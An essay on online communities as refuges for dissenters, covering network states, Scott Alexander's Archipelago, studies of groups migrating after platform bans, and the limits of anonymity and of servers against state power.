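In *The Network State* (2022), the American technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes starting with an online community and acquiring land later. The community would learn to act together, buy property around the world, and eventually win diplomatic recognition. Its territory would consist of scattered houses, streets and perhaps towns, connected by the internet.

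His plan has more to do with moral dissent than most. He wants each community to start from "one commandment", a moral claim that its founders think the rest of society gets wrong. His examples include a society that bans sugar and one whose members may take medicines that regulators have not approved. The sugar-free society needs only private property and willing members, but he accepts that the other needs a government's permission.

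Recognition is the weak part of the plan. Somaliland has had its own government, army and elections for most of the time since it broke away from Somalia in 1991, but no United Nations member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. A few thousand people with scattered flats would have far less to offer another state. Without recognition, their homes remain under local law. In 2024 Srinivasan opened the Network School in Forest City, Malaysia. Students who want to build new countries live there under Malaysian law, which allows up to twenty years in prison for sex between men.

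The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sketched a more complete system in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), similar to Nozick's framework and Kukathas's islands of toleration. He imagines an endless supply of empty islands where any group can found a community under its own rules. A central government stops the islands from harming each other and protects everyone's freedom to leave, partly by making sure children hear about the alternatives.

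Alexander suggests that people can live a little like this without islands. Friends who share unusual standards, for example about how to argue or raise children, can hold each other to them while living in an ordinary city. This works well for people whose government already leaves them alone. A gay man in a country that imprisons gay men can join the same kind of group, but the group cannot stop the police from arresting him.

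### Moving after a platform ban

Online communities can move within days when a website expels them, and researchers have followed several that did. Most were hateful groups, because large websites ban those most often.

In 2015 Reddit, a large discussion site, closed two forums, one for mocking fat people and one for mocking Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined more than 100 million Reddit posts and comments in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). Many of the forums' users stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not noticeably increase in the other Reddit forums they moved to.

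Other groups left for sites of their own. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of men bitter about not having sexual partners. Both had fewer active users, newcomers and posts on their new sites. In the Trump group, the remaining users' posts became more hostile. Shiza Ali and colleagues (2021) found a similar trade-off among people who moved to Gab, a site with few rules, after being banned elsewhere. These users posted more often and more abusively, but had smaller potential audiences.

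Other users moved voluntarily. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of thousands of separately run servers. Jiahui He and colleagues (2023) tracked 136,009 of them. Many kept using Twitter as well, and about 96% joined the largest quarter of the servers. Although Mastodon had no single owner, a small number of administrators still ran the servers that most of these users joined.

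We can cautiously apply these studies to kinder dissenters. A banned group of abolitionists would probably survive a move too, but it would meet fewer strangers. A persecuted church needs only to keep its committed members together, but a campaign to change the law also has to persuade strangers.

Some groups have done well after leaving. In 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended hundreds of accounts, many of them belonging to fans who wrote stories about existing fictional characters, often with gay romances. Fans responded by founding a charity and building their own site, Archive of Our Own, which now holds more than ten million works. Because they owned the servers, no company could close the site to please its advertisers, though governments could still block it, as China did in 2020.

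### What an online refuge can protect

Many people first learn from an online group that others share their doubts. Shulem Deen belonged to a strict Hasidic Jewish village in New York State, and in 2003 he began writing an anonymous blog about losing his faith. Through it he found readers and friends with the same doubts while he still lived in the village. These friendships did not make leaving much easier. In 2005 the village's religious court ordered him out as a heretic, and he later lost contact with his children.

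The clearest advantage of the new refuges over the old ones is online publishing. Huguenot pastors needed smugglers to get their sermons into France, but a writer in Berlin can now reach readers in Tehran in seconds if those readers can get around the censors.

Anonymity is less reliable. In 2015 a Saudi agent working as a Twitter engineer looked up the private data of more than 6,000 accounts. Someone trying to identify a writer may not need an insider. When Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models Reddit users' comments and asked them to guess details such as home town, age and income, the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Posting under a false name protects people less than it once did, and spyware on the writer's phone removes that protection entirely.

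Some people have tried to put servers beyond the reach of governments. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began offering data storage on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose occupants claim to be independent. It attracted few customers and had shut down by 2008. Its internet connection ran through other countries, which could have cut it, and its customers were still subject to the police where they lived. Online platforms are also vulnerable to pressure from other companies and governments. Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, went offline for about a month in January 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024, and the following month the company said it would give authorities some data about users who broke its rules.

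An online community cannot protect its members from arrest or violence. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts on X and YouTube, although his two accounts on X had ten followers between them. A later court changed the sentence to thirty years in prison. Avijit Roy, a Bangladeshi-American engineer, founded Mukto-Mona, a website where Bengali atheists and freethinkers could publish, and ran it safely from the United States for years. In February 2015 he went to Dhaka for a book fair, and men with machetes killed him in the street.
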